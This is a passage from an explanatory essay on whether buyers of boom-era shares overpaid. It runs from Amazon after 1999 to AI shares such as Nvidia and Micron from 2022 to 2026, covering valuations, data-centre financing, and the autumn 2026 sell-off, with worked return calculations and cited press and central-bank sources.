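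But Bessembinder's study measured each company's record from its first month on the stock market, so it does not show what investors who bought at a later peak earned. An investor who bought Amazon when it went public in 1997 paid $1.50 a share, adjusted for the splits of the next two years. One who paid $106.69 in December 1999 earned about a seventieth as much on each dollar. The study counts all of the gain since 1997 as wealth that Amazon created.

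In Bessembinder's simulations, an investor who held one randomly chosen share each month for 90 years beat the market only about 4% of the time. An investor who owns every share is certain to own the winners, along with everything else. An investor who buys only the companies that look like winners needs to know how often such companies win.

Suppose an investor in December 1999 put equal sums into ten internet companies at peak prices, and all of them except Amazon became worthless. After 26 years the investor would have 4.3 times the original money, a return of 5.8% a year. The S&P 500 multiplied an investor's money 7.5 times over the same period. To match the index, one company in every six would have had to do as well as Amazon. A real portfolio would have had a few moderate survivors, so a somewhat smaller share would have been enough. But Amazon's return was among the best of any large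 company in those years, and no reasonable buyer would have expected one company in six to equal it.

By the same calculation, and assuming the alternative was failure, Amazon's price was fair if the company had about a 17% chance of doing as well as it did. As in Ben's patent case, nobody can say what the chance was, so the shareholders' gain does not prove that they paid a fair price.

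## Shares in artificial intelligence, 2022 to 2026

Some buyers of shares in artificial intelligence have already lost money while much of their forecast was coming true, though their long-term returns won't be known for years. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI companies use to train and run their models. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier, according to Croucher. Within days its shares were 48% below their high.

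### One forecast, several purchase dates

The 48% figure comes from *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* by the *Wall Street Journal* columnist James Mackintosh (2026), published on November 22. Three months earlier, *The AI boom*, by five economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), put the rise in Nvidia's share price since 2022 at 20-fold. A price that rises 20-fold and then falls 48% is still more than ten times its starting level.

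Figures for purchases in June 2025 come from the Chinese financial site 金融界's *“这正是互联网泡沫破裂的方式！”分析师警告* (2026). In the year to mid-June 2026, Nvidia rose 44% and Micron, which makes memory chips, rose 770%. For purchases at the 2026 high, the figures are again Mackintosh's, with Micron down 53% by November 22. Combining these figures gives the following results:

| Share and purchase date | Result at the November 22 figures | Result if the price then rose 20% |
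|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 | At least 10.4 times the money | At least 12.5 times |
| Nvidia, June 2025 | A loss of 25% at worst | A loss of 10% at worst |
| Nvidia, 2026 high | A loss of 48% | A loss of 38% |
| Micron, June 2025 | At least 4.1 times the money | At least 4.9 times |
| Micron, 2026 high | A loss of 53% | A loss of 44% |

The results for 2022 and 2025 are minimums because the highs may have been above the June and August prices. The last column allows for trading up to early December. Nvidia's shares jumped on November 23, then dropped 7.8% on December 4, so the price on that day is uncertain. Even a 20% rise would have left buyers at the high with a large loss.

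All these buyers could have forecast that companies would spend enormous sums on AI chips. The 2022 buyer earned at least 60% a year, while the buyer at the 2026 high lost about half the investment. Few people in 2022 could have known how much companies would spend, so the early buyer also took a bigger risk, and part of the gain was luck.

Investors who borrowed did worse. Colliander (2026), in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, reports that the American hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed in July 2026, when the bets it had made on AI with borrowed money failed. The money it managed fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion. If an investor had put up $100, borrowed another $100 and bought Nvidia at its high, the $200 of shares would have fallen to $104, leaving $4 after the loan. A lender would probably have forced a sale earlier, and the investor would then have missed any later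 recovery in the share price.

### What Nvidia's price assumed

Cisco shares cost about 190 times earnings at their peak. In June 2026, Nvidia shares cost about 21 times the profit analysts expected over the following year, slightly less than the S&P 500 at 21.5. Among other chip companies, Broadcom cost 24 times expected profit and Micron 10. By this measure, the leading AI shares were ordinary or cheap.

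Ara's *ECB experts warn that the AI bubble is close to bursting* (2026) puts Nvidia's market value above $5 trillion in mid-August. A value of $5 trillion at 21 times expected profit implies about $240 billion of profit a year. Nvidia could plausibly earn that if it kept about half of its sales as profit, since its sales were running at about $460 billion a year by autumn.

The table takes $5 trillion as Nvidia's value at the high and $2.6 trillion, which is 48% less, as its value after the fall. It keeps expected profit at $240 billion in both cases and ignores dividends and changes in the number of shares. It then shows how fast profit would have to grow for ten years to give a buyer the required return:

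| Assumptions | Growth needed at $5 trillion | Growth needed at $2.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 8% return, final multiple of 20 | 8.5% a year | 1.7% a year |
| 10% return, final multiple of 20 | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| 10% return, final multiple of 15 | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| As in the second row, but profit halves first | 18.5% | 11.0% |

A required return of 10% is more realistic than 8%, because ten-year US government bonds pay about 5%. The high may have been above $5 trillion, and every extra 10% on the price raises the growth needed by about one percentage point.

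Growth of 10.5% a year is far below the 35% that Cisco's price required, but Nvidia was already huge. Its profit would have to reach about $650 billion a year, which at the same profit margin means sales of about $1.3 trillion. Most of those sales would have to come from the companies that build data centres. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce for nine of the largest, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba. TrendForce expects their combined capital spending (on buildings and equipment) to rise 106% in 2026 to $957 billion, and to pass $1.5 trillion in 2027. Nvidia's price at the high therefore required yearly sales almost as large as all the capital spending expected from those nine companies in 2027, which also has to cover buildings, power supplies and other firms' chips. New customers could make up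 the difference over ten years, but the growth that Nvidia's price required is demanding.

The last row of the table matters most, because profits at the height of a spending boom may not last. A buyer who pays 21 times a company's profit has paid 42 times if that profit then halves. Tom Essaye, founder of the research firm Sevens Report Research, questioned in June whether the profits would last. Investors normally pay high multiples for fast-growing companies, so he took the low ones as a sign that investors doubted the profits. If Google cancelled ten data centres, he said, Nvidia, Micron and Broadcom would all lose orders. Shipowners in Greenwood and Hanson's study also overpaid in booms because they expected high earnings to last.

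After the fall, growth of only 3.5% a year was enough to justify the price if profits held up. Investors in late November therefore either expected Nvidia's profit to drop, wanted a much higher return for the risk, or were selling too cheaply.

### Who pays for the data centres

According to Croucher, the ECB's November review cites forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. The review also found that free cash flow, the cash a business has left after capital spending, turned negative in 2026 for most of the giant cloud companies, or "hyperscalers". Arete Research's estimate was slightly milder, with capital spending expected to take nearly all the cash from the companies' operations (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*).

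A $5.5 trillion investment in AI would have to bring in roughly $1 trillion a year after running costs to repay investors. This assumes that half the money buys chips that last five years, half buys buildings and power equipment that last twenty, and investors require 10% a year. Some of the $1 trillion could come from advertising, search and ordinary cloud computing, which use the same data centres, or from savings on staff.

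Sales of AI itself were much smaller. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), that was roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Companies had bought AI chips as forecast, but it was still unclear whether customers would pay enough for AI to justify buying them.

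The fibre that telephone companies laid in the 1990s was still useful when demand caught up years later, but a chip that lasts five years loses much of its value if customers arrive late. If it would have earned the same amount each year, a two-year delay cuts its value to the owner by 46% at a 10% discount rate. According to Colliander, the ECB also found that many of the loans used to buy chips run for longer than the chips' useful life.

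The hyperscalers issued more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market in 2026. They also have commitments that are not recorded as debt, such as contracts to rent data centres that others are still building. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports the ECB's estimate that such commitments exceeded $4 trillion in mid-2026. The estimate covers eight companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude.

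Chipmakers also fund some of the demand for their own chips. Nvidia has invested in its customers and backed loans for their data centres. If Nvidia puts $10 billion into a company that spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's sales rise by $10 billion without any new money from outside. An investor who used Nvidia's revenue to check a forecast of demand would have overestimated demand. According to 凤凰网's *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026), the International Monetary Fund counted 14 circular deals in which nearly $1 trillion of shares and debt supported about $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

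Slok is more relaxed about the borrowing, arguing in a paper for the ECB's 2026 forum that pension funds, insurers and state investment funds are providing much of the money and can wait decades to get it back (Slok, 2026). A pension fund that has to pay pensions in twenty years is a better owner of a data centre with a twenty-year life than a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight. This makes lenders less likely to demand repayment all at once. But the argument applies better to the buildings than to the chips, and patient lenders can still lose money if the tenants stop paying.

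### The autumn sell-off

In the week to November 20, 2026, the Nasdaq index fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its companies lost over $4 trillion in market value. Nvidia fell 23% that week despite its results. By then, according to Mackintosh, the S&P 500 was 12% below its high. After a rebound, the selling resumed on December 4, when the Nasdaq fell 2.4% to 24,186.78 and the S&P 500 fell 1.5% to 7,297.07. The main index of chip shares fell 6.4% that day, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026).

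Several other events in the same few weeks could each have lowered prices, so the fall does not by itself prove that AI shares were too expensive, though investors who thought so may feel vindicated.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) explains that central banks around the world had raised interest rates because higher energy prices had pushed up inflation. By the Gordon formula, raising the discount rate from 8% to 9% cuts the value of a share by 17% if its dividends grow 3% a year, and by 25% if they grow 5%. Growth shares could therefore have fallen a long way without anyone changing their forecast of AI.

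Fund investors may have made such falls larger. Baudino, Bosio and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of investor behaviour in highly valued equity markets*, found that money flowing from the euro area into American technology funds reacts more strongly to changes in interest rates and in investors' appetite for risk than money flowing into broader funds. These funds hold little cash, so they have to sell shares when investors withdraw money.

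The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections in early November also worried investors because of a growing backlash against data centres, which push up electricity prices, especially for households. A law that slowed construction would reduce orders for chips, even if demand for AI did not fall.

Investors who correctly forecast rising demand for Nvidia's chips could still lose money, at least for a time. On August 28, 2024, the company reported quarterly revenue of $30.0 billion, up 122 percent from a year earlier and above analysts' average forecast. The shares fell about 6 percent the next day, partly because investors had become used to Nvidia beating forecasts by a wider margin. The loss was temporary for those who held on, as the shares closed at a record high in October.

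Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on November 19, the largest ever, added to the supply of AI shares. Colliander reports the ECB's estimate that American listings would raise about $212 billion in 2026, compared with $44 billion in 2025. In Miller's account of disagreement among investors, extra shares lower prices, and Greenwood and colleagues counted heavy share issues among the warning signs of a crash.

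Some of these causes are easier to rule out on particular days. On December 4 the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell to 5.02%, which should have helped growth shares, yet AI shares dropped. The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that most American shares rose during trading that day. So the news about OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's accounts explains that day's fall better than interest rates do. By Mackintosh's count, health care shares had gained 24% since late April, so over the autumn investors were mostly moving out of AI rather than out of shares altogether. This doesn't show how much of the selling came from fears about politics and financing and how much from a judgement that the shares had cost too much.

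Some AI shares were still rising. Anthropic's fell below their issue price on their fourth day of trading, then rose for seven days in a row to a new high on December 4, the day Nvidia lost 7.8%.

The sell-off is a poor test of whether buyers overpaid, because the price fell for several reasons at once. AI shares fell largely together, so they count as little more than one case. It is also too early to tell whether the forecast was right, since buyers at the high needed ten years of profit growth and had seen a few months of it.

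### A correction even if AI succeeds

The ECB economists, writing in their own names rather than the bank's, had warned on August 17 that share prices were likely to fall whether or not their high level was rational. One reason was Pástor and Veronesi's theory that investors demand a higher risk premium as a technology spreads through the whole economy, and the other was that overconfident investors push prices too high.

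The price falls that followed do not strongly support their argument. They gave no date or size for the correction and said prices could end up much higher afterwards, so almost any later price path would fit. Gutierrez and Ready also found that the first theory doesn't normally produce a crash, which weakens one of the two reasons for the argument. Nvidia's sales kept growing while its shares fell, as Pástor and Veronesi's theory predicts, but rising interest rates or a political threat to data centres would produce the same pattern.

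The second reason depends on what investors expected. In its November review the ECB judged that AI share prices rested on "very ambitious earnings expectations". *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, points out that share prices had run far ahead of the prices of AI companies' debt. Some gap is normal because shareholders gain from enormous success and lenders do not, but a wide one suggests that shareholders were more hopeful than lenders.

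### Comparing 2026 with 2000

Mackintosh compared seven technology companies that were on the market in both booms. The table shows how far each share had fallen from its high by the end of 2000 and by November 22, 2026:

| Company | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | −60% | −64% |
| Oracle | −37% | −60% |
| Cisco | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | −54% | −42% |
| Seagate | −37% | −60% |
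| Nvidia | −62% | −48% |

The average fall was 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026. Mackintosh concludes that it would be hard to say from these figures that one was obviously a burst bubble and the other was not. The S&P 500 fell almost 15% from its high to the end of 2000, slightly more than in 2026.

The comparison includes only companies that survived, so it leaves out the worst losses of 2000. It also shows how far prices fell but not how high they had been relative to profits, which was the biggest difference between Cisco in 2000 and Nvidia in 2026. After the end of 2000, the United States entered a recession and the Nasdaq kept falling until October 2002. In early December 2026 the United States had not had a recession, although employers cut 6,000 more jobs in November than they created.

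### The case for holding on

Optimists can point to real profits. Croucher notes that even the ECB concedes that hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly kept pace with expectations. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also have large businesses outside AI that could absorb a disappointment in AI, which most internet companies of 1999 lacked. They can also postpone data centres and rent spare computing power to other customers.

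Part of those earnings, though, came from the boom in AI shares. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, recorded gains when their stakes in Anthropic rose in value. Such gains can reverse when share prices fall, and are not evidence that customers are paying more for AI.

The technology analyst Dan Ives called the November fall a "panic driven sell-off" and advised against selling. He could be right, because a temporary fall and a lasting one look the same at first. Amazon's and Cisco's shares both collapsed after the internet boom, but only Amazon's buyers went on to beat the market. The size of a fall is a poor guide to which of these a share will resemble. The profits needed to justify the new price are a more useful measure, and for Nvidia they were much easier to reach after the November fall than before.

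Richard Saperstein, who manages money at Treasury Partners, thinks slower spending on AI would free up cash at hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Amazon and make the boom last longer. That would benefit the hyperscalers' shareholders, but Nvidia would lose orders whenever these companies postponed a data centre. Two investors who both foresee a long future for AI could therefore get opposite results from the same cut in spending, depending on whether they own the hyperscalers or Nvidia.
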